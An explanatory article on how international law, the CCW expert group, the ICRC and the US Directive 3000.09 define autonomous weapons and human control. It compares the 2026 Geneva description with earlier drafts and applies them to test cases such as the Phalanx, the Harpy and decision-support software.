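# How EU and International Law Define Autonomous Weapons, and What Meaningful Human Control Means

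## What a legal definition of a weapon does

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Most such weapons store a target profile, such as a radar signal or the shape of a vehicle, and attack when their sensors detect a match. The people who launch one know what kind of target it will attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) observes that they do not necessarily know which specific target it will hit, where or when.

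Government officials, scholars and campaigners have debated autonomous weapons since 2013, mainly at the United Nations in Geneva, and for most of that time states had no common definition. A group of government experts agreed on a description in September 2026, but national governments, the Red Cross and the European Parliament still use their own wording. The differences matter because a rule on autonomous weapons applies only to what its definition covers. If the definition is narrow, a state can support a ban and still keep weapons that other states would call autonomous. A broad definition covers equipment that armed forces have relied on for decades, and their governments will hesitate to accept strict rules for it.

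### Scope and prohibition

Weapons treaties usually start with a definition, which sets out the objects they cover. They then prohibit some of those objects, or some ways of using them, and may apply lighter duties to the rest.

*Amended Protocol II*, the 1996 treaty on landmines and booby traps, shows the difference between defining a weapon and banning it. Article 2 defines a mine as a munition on, under or near the ground that is built to go off through the "presence, proximity or contact" of people or vehicles. This covers both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, but the main prohibitions are much narrower. States may not use anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and they may use anti-personnel mines without self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. The treaty therefore covers ordinary anti-tank mines without banning them.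 An army may lay them but must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from them.

A government that wants to protect a particular weapon can therefore seek a narrower prohibition, an exclusion clause, or a definition that omits the weapon. Omission has the widest effect, because it exempts the weapon from any duties on testing, training and supervision as well as from the ban. The weapon is then subject only to the general law of armed conflict and any other treaty that covers it.

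### The CCW and its consensus rule

The mines protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, and states have held their main talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention. The convention contains general provisions, while its five protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. Any party may propose another protocol, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (the "expert group") has met under the convention to examine lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the term used in Geneva. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a bulletin by disarmament campaigners who monitor the talks, the parties asked the group in 2023 to formulate, again by consensus, elements of an instrument "without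 prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair circulated successive drafts, known as the rolling text, from 2024, and the group adopted its report in September 2026.

Consensus can produce strong rules. In 1995 the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. A year later they could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention (UNODA, *CCW Amended Protocol II*). In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thought the parties were unlikely ever to agree to negotiate a new protocol on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats at the November 2026 review conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which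 bears out that forecast, at least for now. A definition adopted by consensus has to be acceptable to the states that own the weapons in question, which is one reason to read its wording closely.

The Geneva drafts follow the same two-part structure as the mines protocol. In the draft report that went to the experts in August 2026, paragraph 25 described LAWS and paragraphs 31 to 34 contained the prohibitions, including a ban on using LAWS whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called paragraph 25 the "foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urged states not to narrow it. The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but as a new paragraph among the prohibitions, leaving the description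 unchanged. Many delegations had argued along similar lines in a drafting session covered by Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. They said a broad description would not outlaw every autonomous weapon, since states would decide what to ban in the section on prohibitions and an exclusion clause could address remaining concerns.

### Duties that apply to every weapon

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already limits autonomous weapons, however states define them. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish weapons law, under which a weapon can be unlawful in itself, from targeting law, which governs how armed forces use otherwise lawful weapons. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective. Most disputes about autonomous weapons concern targeting law. Its central duties are in *Additional Protocol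 I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions.

The rule of distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Whether an object is a military objective can depend on how it is being used at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that recognises buses by their shape would match the bus in both cases.

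Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Applying this rule means comparing two unlike things in a particular situation, and the result can change as civilians enter or leave the area.

Precautions in attack (Article 57) are duties of conduct. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm. Armed forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. They cannot carry out this last duty while a weapon is in flight if it cannot be recalled after launch.

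Lawyers disagree about when operators must verify a target that a machine finds. In the ICRC's view, they must do so before they launch the weapon. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so operators cannot fully meet it when they activate the weapon.

Article 36 of the same protocol imposes a further duty, long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, reviewers must examine the weapon's design together with how the armed forces expect to use it, and must review it again if someone later modifies it. The protocol prescribes no procedure. Each state reviews its own weapons, and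 the ICRC can only encourage governments to share the results.

Article 36 also binds only the parties to the protocol. The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 of them as of June 2025. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Two of the test cases below, the American Phalanx and the Israeli Harpy, therefore come from countries that Article 36 does not bind as treaty law. Some states outside the protocol carry out reviews anyway, and the ICRC derives a duty to do so from the general obligation to ensure respect for humanitarian law.

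### In, on and out of the loop

People debating autonomous weapons often describe human involvement by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon senses, decides and acts. With a person *in* the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people *out of* the loop, nobody approves or supervises the weapon's attacks after activation.

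The vocabulary is convenient but rough. One weapon can move between the three positions during a mission. For example, a person may be in the loop when the weapon acquires a target and out of the loop when it strikes. The label also doesn't show whether a supervisor has two seconds or ten minutes to intervene. Autonomy comes in degrees, as the literature surveyed in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) generally accepts, but a legal definition has to draw a line somewhere.

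### Capability or control

Drafters have drawn that line in two main ways. A capability-based definition classifies a weapon by what it can do without a person. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's, which covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The weapon only has to be capable of this, and the department expressly includes weapons with a person on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it.

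A control-based definition may cover only weapons that are not under human control, or only weapons that cannot be. The second kind of definition would leave out a weapon that has a working stop button but is operating with nobody watching it, because its design still allows for human control.

In 2023, according to UNODA's summary, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and to regulate all other types of autonomous weapons. Lack of control here helps identify which autonomous weapons to ban. If drafters put the same words in the definition of an autonomous weapon, the treaty would cover only the weapons to be banned, and the duty to regulate the others would apply to nothing.

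In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that a definition should not decide the debate it is meant to serve, which is a further reason for caution about building lack of control into it. If autonomy means that nobody can control a weapon or sufficiently predict its behaviour, then an autonomous weapon almost certainly breaks existing law, and the only reasonable conclusion is a ban. States could adopt such a ban and give up very little, because the weapons it covered would almost certainly be illegal already.

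Capability-based definitions can instead be too broad. Lundgren and Wood consider the American wording far too broad for most purposes. They point out that it could even cover a chatbot that identifies foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda, if "target" and "engage" mean what they sometimes mean in information warfare. They still use similar wording as a starting point, but would add narrower terms for particular systems and purposes. Much of the objection to breadth also no longer applies once a treaty separates what it covers from what it prohibits, because it can then cover a weapon while placing few obligations on its owner. Breadth can still be a political problem, since governments may doubt that the rules for their existing weapons will stay light.

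### Seven test cases

The following weapons and systems differ in who chooses the target and when, and in whether anyone can still stop the attack. Some are real, and others are invented to isolate a single feature.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. The US Navy developed it and has used it since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. As Sari describes, during an engagement it searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input.

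The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for signals from enemy radars and dives onto the source. The people who launch it choose the area and the type of signal, but they do not need to know in advance which radar it will hit.

An anti-personnel mine lies in place until a person's presence, proximity or contact sets it off. The technology is old, mechanically simple and needs no computer. The soldier who lays the mine chooses its location but not who sets it off or when.

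The fourth case is a drone that an operator locks onto one target, such as a particular tank. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone follows the image of that tank and completes the attack alone. Ukrainian forces have used drones with this kind of terminal guidance against Russia, and the case represents the type rather than a particular model.

A hypothetical drone has a switch with two modes. In one, it finds targets and an operator must approve each attack. In the other, it attacks whatever matches its target profile. Some air-defence systems already offer a comparable choice, and Lundgren and Wood use a similar example, in which overseers switch armed drones on a reconnaissance flight to "reconnaissance and strike" after the drones find enemy positions.

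In a hypothetical case, an army releases a large swarm of small armed drones that divide an area among themselves and attack only vehicles, which they recognise by shape and heat. No one can recall the drones or change their instructions after launch, and they attack vehicles whether or not anyone is inside.

The last case is a decision-support system, software that sifts intelligence data and produces a list of recommended targets. A person approves the list, and other forces carry out the strikes with ordinary weapons. Armed forces already use such systems, which account for much of the current automation of targeting, according to Sari. The software applies no force, and the person who approves its list may study each entry for an hour or accept it in seconds.

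## Selecting and engaging targets without a person

The most widely used definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the verbs "select" and "engage". The United States adopted such a definition in 2012, and the ICRC uses similar words. "Engage" has caused little trouble, but "select" is harder to interpret because it can refer to a commander deciding that enemy radars are worth attacking, a machine finding one particular radar, or the steps in between.

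### The American directive

The United States defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that binds its own armed forces. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) observes that this definition depends on the operator's role rather than how sophisticated the weapon is.

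The directive calls autonomous weapons with a person on the loop "operator-supervised". They must be designed to let the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon itself may search for and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer to the point of impact, as long as the operator decides which targets or groups to attack. The test-case drone that follows one tank after losing its radio link is therefore semi-autonomous.

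The department's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does "a particular model of tank or aircraft". The Harpy is autonomous because its crew chooses a type of radar signal and not a particular group of radars.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case the directive does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they could be completing an attack on the group the brigade chose or selecting targets themselves.

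The two definitions also differ in that an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its owners *intend* to use only against targets an operator has chosen. Some weapons fit both. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators must approve each attack. The directive's approval rules treat a weapon with both modes, like the two-mode drone among the test cases, as autonomous. However, a weapon can apparently pass as semi-autonomous if its software can select targets but the armed forces do not intend to use that ability.

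The department also uses intention to classify homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. They are semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the intended target when it switches on. Sari notes that the same missile moves towards the autonomous category if a crew fires it into a wide area to hit any target of a certain class.

A US Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects in sudden or massed attacks. The Phalanx gun, for example, is an autonomous weapon when a ship uses it against missiles, but that use needs no senior review. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense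 can waive the review for other autonomous weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. But the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require a person in the loop.

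The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) replaced "human operator" with "operator", which makes no difference because both versions define an operator as a person. It also changed the definition of target selection from "the determination" that the weapon should engage a target to "the identification" of a target for engagement. This second change could matter more, because a determination is a decision to attack something, while an identification may be only a finding about what it is.

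On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within ninety days, followed by annual reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A defence bill approved by a House committee the same day also calls for an update, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The ninety days ended in early September, but news coverage up to early December 2026 reported no new version, so the 2023 wording is the latest known.

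### The Red Cross's wording

The ICRC's 2026 definition, as Sari quotes it, covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". In 2014, the ICRC introduced the idea of "critical functions" to distinguish the automated tasks that raise legal and ethical concerns from the many others in modern weapons, such as navigation and self-diagnosis. The critical functions it first listed were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

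In 2015 the ICRC reduced the list to two functions, selecting and attacking, by defining "select" broadly. To select a target was to "search for or detect, identify, track" and choose it. To attack a target was to intercept, use force against, neutralise, damage or destroy it.

States have broadly accepted this account of attacking, or engaging. In a September 2025 working paper on the autonomy of these weapons, the United States said that after activation such a system can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" without an operator. Sari found no competing interpretation in the expert group's records. States have argued about whether the weapon must be able to kill, but that dispute is about the word "lethal".

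Whether to name identification separately has been less settled. In 2025 the expert group's chair shortened the draft description to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it. Many delegations welcomed the change, while others insisted that the two were distinct stages. The ICRC then proposed naming identification as a separate function, which Sari calls a reversal of its earlier position. In its proposal, a weapon identifies a target when it scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a predetermined profile. The ICRC also specified that a weapon would still count as autonomous if a person had set its targets or written the profile. Its own 2026 definition nevertheless kept the two verbs "select" and "engage".

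### Five meanings of "identify"

A separate verb needs its own definition, and Sari found in the group's records that delegates had been using this one in at least five ways. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy mobile rocket launchers.

"Identification" may mean detection, when the drone's sensors register that something stands out from the background without establishing what it is. It may mean confirmation, when the drone recognises the one launcher that an analyst marked before take-off. The most common meaning now, which the ICRC also proposed, is matching, when the drone searches an area and finds an object that fits its stored profile of a launcher. Some delegates use the word for work people do before the flight, when they decide that launchers are targets and write the profile. Others use it for a legal judgement that the object is a military objective and that the army may attack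 it.

If a definition requires a weapon to identify, select and engage targets, the meaning of "identify" can change which weapons it covers. If identifying means detecting, the word excludes almost nothing, since any weapon that looks for targets needs a sensor. If it means matching objects to a target profile, the definition still covers the Harpy and the vehicle-hunting swarm. If it means writing the profile, the definition covers neither, because people did that before launch. The legal meaning is the most convenient for a government that wants to keep a weapon outside the definition. It could argue that its drone only compares shapes and makes no legal judgement, so the drone does not identify targets and is not autonomous, however little anyone supervises it.

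British officials made a similar argument about the word "select" in 2018, telling the expert group that a system like the Phalanx can detect a target using parameters its controller has set, but cannot both detect and select one through its own reasoning. Under the American directive, however, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon.

### How much of the selecting a weapon does

Sari distinguishes a narrow sense of "select" from a wide one. In the narrow sense, to select is to choose between things that someone or something has already identified. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which applies when armed forces can choose between several military objectives, uses the word this way. In the wide sense, selection also includes finding and checking the candidates.

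Selection in the wide sense happens over several stages, as NATO's targeting procedure shows. The alliance's council first approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts locate and describe candidates, and others check the quality of the intelligence. Reviewers then assess whether each candidate is a lawful objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. The commander approves a ranked list, and the unit carrying out the attack must confirm that what it sees is the target on the list. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff go through a compressed version of the same process.

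Weapons differ in how much they do themselves in selecting and engaging targets. At the low end, people choose one target in advance and send the weapon against it. A guided bomb that flies to fixed coordinates does not select a target. A missile aimed at a specific air-defence radar may use the radar's signal to improve its accuracy, but people have already chosen the radar. In its September 2025 paper, the United States argued that "it makes sense" to exclude such weapons from the description of LAWS.

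The Harpy is in the middle of the range, among weapons that search for members of a category. It compares the signals it detects with a library that people loaded before launch, and attacks a match without further confirmation. It may have to choose between several matches. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets where radio control is impossible, according to Just Security.

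The most autonomous weapon would run the whole process, from finding possible targets to judging their legal status and attacking them. Sari considers this unrealistic for now. Even headquarters automate only separate tasks, and a drone has less computing power and access to less intelligence than they do. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that, according to a UN panel, Libyan government forces used against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described a "fire, forget and find" capability, which the manufacturer disputes. Even if the panel was right, its account shows at most that the drone found targets by itself, not that it checked intelligence or assessed legality on board. Sari's judgement is about current technology, and better AI could make it outdated.

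Mines do not fit well anywhere on this range. Sari groups them with weapons that do no selecting, because a mine typically reacts to a stimulus without comparing candidates. That is a weak reason for placing them beside a guided bomb, which does no selecting because people have already picked its target. A soldier who lays a mine has not picked one. A mine that explodes under a tank but not under a footstep also applies a criterion, though a very simple one. The American directive avoids the question by excluding mines. The September 2025 paper takes a similar approach, noting that the 1996 mines protocol already provides "a sound legal framework".

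### "And" or "or"

In 2019 the expert group adopted its first formally agreed conclusion on the subject, which named autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic of these weapons. The word "or" makes the formula broad, since autonomy in any one of the three functions satisfies it. The table compares it with a formula that uses "and". In the table, "identify" means matching a potential target against a profile, and "select" means choosing what to attack.

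| System | Identifies | Selects | Engages | "Identify, select *and* engage" | "Identify, select *or* engage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Covered | Covered |
| Two-mode drone in approval mode | Machine | Person | Machine | Not covered | Covered |
| Drone locked onto one tank | Person | Person | Machine | Not covered | Covered |
| Software that recommends targets | Machine | Person | Other forces | Not covered | Covered, unless the definition is limited to weapons |

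If a definition joins verbs such as "select" and "engage" with "and", a weapon must do everything listed, so a longer list covers fewer weapons, whereas with "or" a weapon qualifies by doing any one of them.

In Geneva, states that preferred "and" did so largely to avoid restricting weapons that armed forces already use lawfully, while those that preferred "or" worried about loopholes. There were precedents for both words. A group of states led by the United States used "or" in a 2022 paper. A year later, a similar group's draft articles used "and" in the preamble but "or" in one of the articles. In 2025 supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion in support, although its text uses "or". The 2026 drafts use "and".

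Under the "and" formula, a government can take a system out of the definition by assigning one function to a person. If selecting means giving final approval, the system falls outside the definition even when the operator accepts every target it proposes. A compromise draft of November 2024 was meant to close this loophole by covering systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. It would have covered the two-mode drone even in approval mode.

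Sari argues that the compromise does not work. If people select the targets in advance and the machine finds and attacks them, the machine only carries out their decision. If people identify all the targets and the machine selects from them, the arrangement is either impractical or amounts to automatic fire at those targets. The second point is persuasive, since it is hard to think of a reason to build such a weapon. The first assumes that the person selecting makes a real choice, which critics of hurried approval doubt.

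### Dividing the work between operator and machine

Sari would return to the two verbs "select and engage" and give "select" its wide meaning. Drafters would then ask which parts of selection people do before they activate the weapon and which parts they leave to it, because neither identification nor selection is ever fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon. Before a Harpy takes off, for example, people have decided that radars are targets and chosen the signals it will look for. If every autonomous weapon depends on some human work of this kind, a government cannot cite such work as proof that its own weapon is not autonomous, which answers the argument about the drone that only compares shapes.

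The premise depends partly on how selection is defined. If selection means only what happens after launch, the Harpy does all the selecting. Sari accepts that the word can be used this way but objects that this leaves out an essential human contribution. The premise also depends on technology. If software could determine on its own which kinds of object to attack, people might contribute little beyond a general goal.

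Classifying a weapon by how work is divided between it and its operator gives sensible answers in most cases. For Sari, what matters is who selects the individual target or group of targets. The terminally guided drone is not autonomous, because the operator chose the tank it is following. The Harpy, the Phalanx and the swarm are autonomous, because they find their own individual targets. The two-mode drone is harder to classify, because the division of work changes when someone turns the switch. The test therefore classifies a use of the drone, but a state that wants to buy or export one needs to know how the law classifies the drone itself. The American directive is clearer here, because it counts a weapon as autonomous if it has an autonomous mode.

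The test also leaves open how much the person must do. Sari suggests that a wide reading of "select" addresses cases where a person's approval is only nominal, presumably because a machine that searches, matches and ranks does most of the selecting. This only partly solves the problem, because the definition still requires the weapon to act without human intervention, and a click on "approve" is an intervention. To cover such a system, drafters would have to specify which human decisions count as intervention.

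### Why decision-support systems fall outside

Decision-support systems may do much of the selecting, but they do not engage targets. Sari gives the example of Project Maven, an American programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. He also cites Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly combines intelligence sources and can check, for instance, whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address. Both produce information for people, and at least one human decision comes between that information and an attack. Military manuals in many countries define a weapon by its capacity to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Such software lacks that capacity, so the rules on weapons, including definitions of autonomous weapons, do not apply to it.

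A weapon *system* includes the part that explodes and the sensors, computers and communications links that the weapon directly needs to work, even if these are far away. Suppose an army connects its target-recommendation software to a missile battery. If an officer must approve each target, the software is a decision-support system and the missiles are ordinary weapons. If the army removes the approval step and the battery fires at every target the software recommends, the software and the missiles together form an autonomous weapon system, even if the software itself has not changed.

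Only the officer's approval separates the two, and the difference is small if the officer spends two seconds on each entry. The software, targets and missiles may be the same in both cases. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, responds by proposing to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security raises a related difficulty about AI agents that would plan and test courses of action for commanders. The American directive classifies weapons, but the autonomy may lie in the network that connects them, so it is unclear where these agents would fall.

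There is still a good reason to define an autonomous weapon as a system that applies force. Without that requirement, a weapons treaty could cover much of military intelligence, including software whose results analysts study for days. The people who approve targets also remain bound to verify them, whatever software they use. But a treaty that regulates only autonomous weapons will not cover an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. States that want to prevent this need a rule about how people approve targets, and it would have to apply to decision-support systems as well as weapons.

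## The description of autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25 contains a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system that no party to the CCW blocked. A week later the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told states that it had spent thirty days in formal meetings since 2024, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair proposed stopping the clock on the evening of the last day, a Friday, and the session ended in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

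Paragraph 25 consists of a main sentence and lettered subparagraphs. Sari quotes the main sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Under that sentence, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target so that "loss of life" results, with no human operator intervening. Subparagraph (a) deals with targets that people choose in advance, (b) deals with uses that kill nobody, and (c) leaves room for states to understand the term differently later.

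The description came out of a rolling text that the chair introduced at the group's second session of 2024 and revised repeatedly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows that new versions of the opening section appeared on two successive days in September 2025. The table compares the adopted sentence with two late drafts, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* and the June 2026 version quoted in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), written by a member of the American delegation from 2022 to 2025.

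| Element | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Ability | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | Identify, select and engage | Identify, select and engage | Identify, select and engage |
| Deadly effect | Not in the main sentence | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
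| Missing intervention | By "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | By "a human operating the system" | By "a human being operating the system" |

The phrases "operating together" and "loss of life" entered the main sentence only around the final week of talks, and they have caused the most argument.

### Weapons and components "operating together"

The first phrase determines which sensors, computers and communications links belong to the weapon. Earlier drafts used the word "integrated", as in the November 2024 text's "integrated combination" of weapons and components. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group had provisionally found consensus on that text. Later drafts added "functionally", which made clear that the parts had to be linked by what they did and not by how they were mounted. Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, reads functional integration to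 mean that a component counts only if the weapon needs it to operate. For instance, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data.

Some delegations were unhappy with the term. On 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session, the South Korean delegate supported an American proposal to refer instead to components "whose integrative functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, not an official record, includes the exchange. Germany and Colombia were flexible about the wording, as was New Zealand's delegate, provided the text still required that weapons and components "operate together" to enable the three functions. The adopted phrase is very close to New Zealand's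 explanation.

The chair told the group on the same day that the new formula "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one, while avoiding a term that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this. Engineers normally design functional integration into a weapon, as with a missile and the launcher it needs. Equipment can operate together much more loosely. Suppose an army links its drones, ground radars and satellites to several missile batteries. On Monday a drone photographs a vehicle, a computer at headquarters matches the image to a target profile, and the nearest battery fires. On Tuesday a radar and a different battery do the same work. Each day a different combination of equipment has identified, selected and engaged a target, and nobody could have listed the parts of that combination in advance.

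The word "capable" widens the description further. Read literally, it could cover a sensor merely because it may contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon, according to EJIL: Talk!. Equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon might then need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Sari finds it unclear whether states intended this breadth, but does not call it a flaw.

The main sentence limits the description to combinations that include a weapon and can complete all three functions without an operator's intervention. A network of sensors is therefore not covered unless it is connected to a launcher that can fire on its data unprompted. Under the narrower wording, a government could have assembled the same network from equipment bought for other purposes and denied that any of it was integrated.

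This looseness is most awkward in legal review. Reviewers can assess a missile together with its launcher. If the combination changes from one day to the next, they would have to review the whole network, along with the rules on what may connect to what, and paragraph 25 contains no guidance on where the network ends.

### Capability, design and intervention

The phrase "is capable of" hardly differs from "can" in ordinary English. It matters here because of the understandings on which the group had worked, which the chair read out on the last day, in a formal session before the adoption. A United Nations transcript records the statement. Under these understandings, "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and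 had not adopted them.

Ireland had opposed such a proposal on 31 August. Its delegate called the addition of "designed to" another loophole that would narrow the scope further, according to the transcript of the United Nations debate. For example, a manufacturer could sell a drone as a tool for strikes that an operator approves, and describe its ability to attack alone as a reserve function for when the radio fails. The drone might then fall outside the description under a test of design or primary purpose, although a test of capability would still cover it. The American directive has a similar weakness because it classifies some weapons as semi-autonomous according to how their owners intend to use them.

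The focus on capability also limits the effect of joining the three verbs with "and". The text read "identify and/or select, and engage" in November 2024 and "select and engage" in September 2025. By December, it again included all three verbs, now joined by "and", and it kept that wording. This seems to let a government take a weapon out of the description by giving one function to a person. But if the test is what the weapon is *able* to do, this works only when the weapon cannot perform that function by itself. The two-mode drone among the test cases is capable of all three functions, even when its operator has switched it to approval mode.

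The last phrase of the main sentence concerns the absence of human intervention. The December 2025 draft required that no operator intervene "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The June draft dropped those words. A government might now argue that any intervention, such as an operator correcting a drone's course, takes a weapon outside the description. That reading is weak, because the phrase about intervention still qualifies the three functions. The United States suggested the later change from "a human" to "a human being", which the South Korean delegate counted among the technical changes.

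The phrase "operating the system" limits whose involvement counts. An engineer who wrote the target profile a year earlier, or a general who approved a list of target types, has contributed to the attack without operating the weapon, so the weapon can still count as autonomous. But an operator who approves each attack does intervene, even if each approval takes only two seconds, so the main sentence does not cover a weapon that cannot fire without that approval.

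### A category of targets or a specific group

Subparagraph (a) distinguishes two ways people can contribute to the choice of targets. Under its first sentence, a weapon still fits the description if people have set only a range of potential targets or their characteristics. The December 2025 draft already contained a version of this sentence, under which a system is not excluded merely because an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". The second sentence makes an exception for weapons sent against a specific target or a specific group of targets that people have chosen.

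The first sentence keeps the Harpy within the description, and the second takes out the drone that an operator has locked onto one tank.

Most of the difficulty concerns the phrase "group of targets". Before the final session, the chair suggested adding "specific" before it. Germany thought this might make the text more precise, while Spain considered it unnecessary but could accept it. The ICRC, supported by Panama and Colombia, wanted "group of specific targets" instead. In the same United Nations transcript, Bangladesh's delegate explained that a "specific group of targets" might let the weapon pick out individual targets within a broader category, while a "group of specific targets" would mean that a person had determined each one.

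The chair's order was kept. On the last day, the chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people name only a category or class, and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack, the first sentence applies and the weapon remains covered. The United Nations transcript records no objection when the chair invited comments.

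This answers part of Bangladesh's worry, because a government cannot exclude a tank-hunting drone from the description by calling "all tanks in the valley" a specific group. But the people in charge need only have determined the group, not each vehicle in it, and a weapon may apparently decide which tank in a chosen column to hit. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction and includes formations of tanks among its examples, so the United States could accept the exception without changing how it classifies weapons.

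Ireland raised a different objection, shared by Brazil, Pakistan and others: an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer a weapon travels and the wider the area it searches. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. There was also concern that excluding fire-and-forget systems, which need no guidance after launch, would make the description too narrow. Germany's delegate thought Brazil's proposal might address this, though it might need some adjustment. New Zealand wanted the exception read narrowly, with no suggestion that weapons covered by it were exempt from other safeguards.

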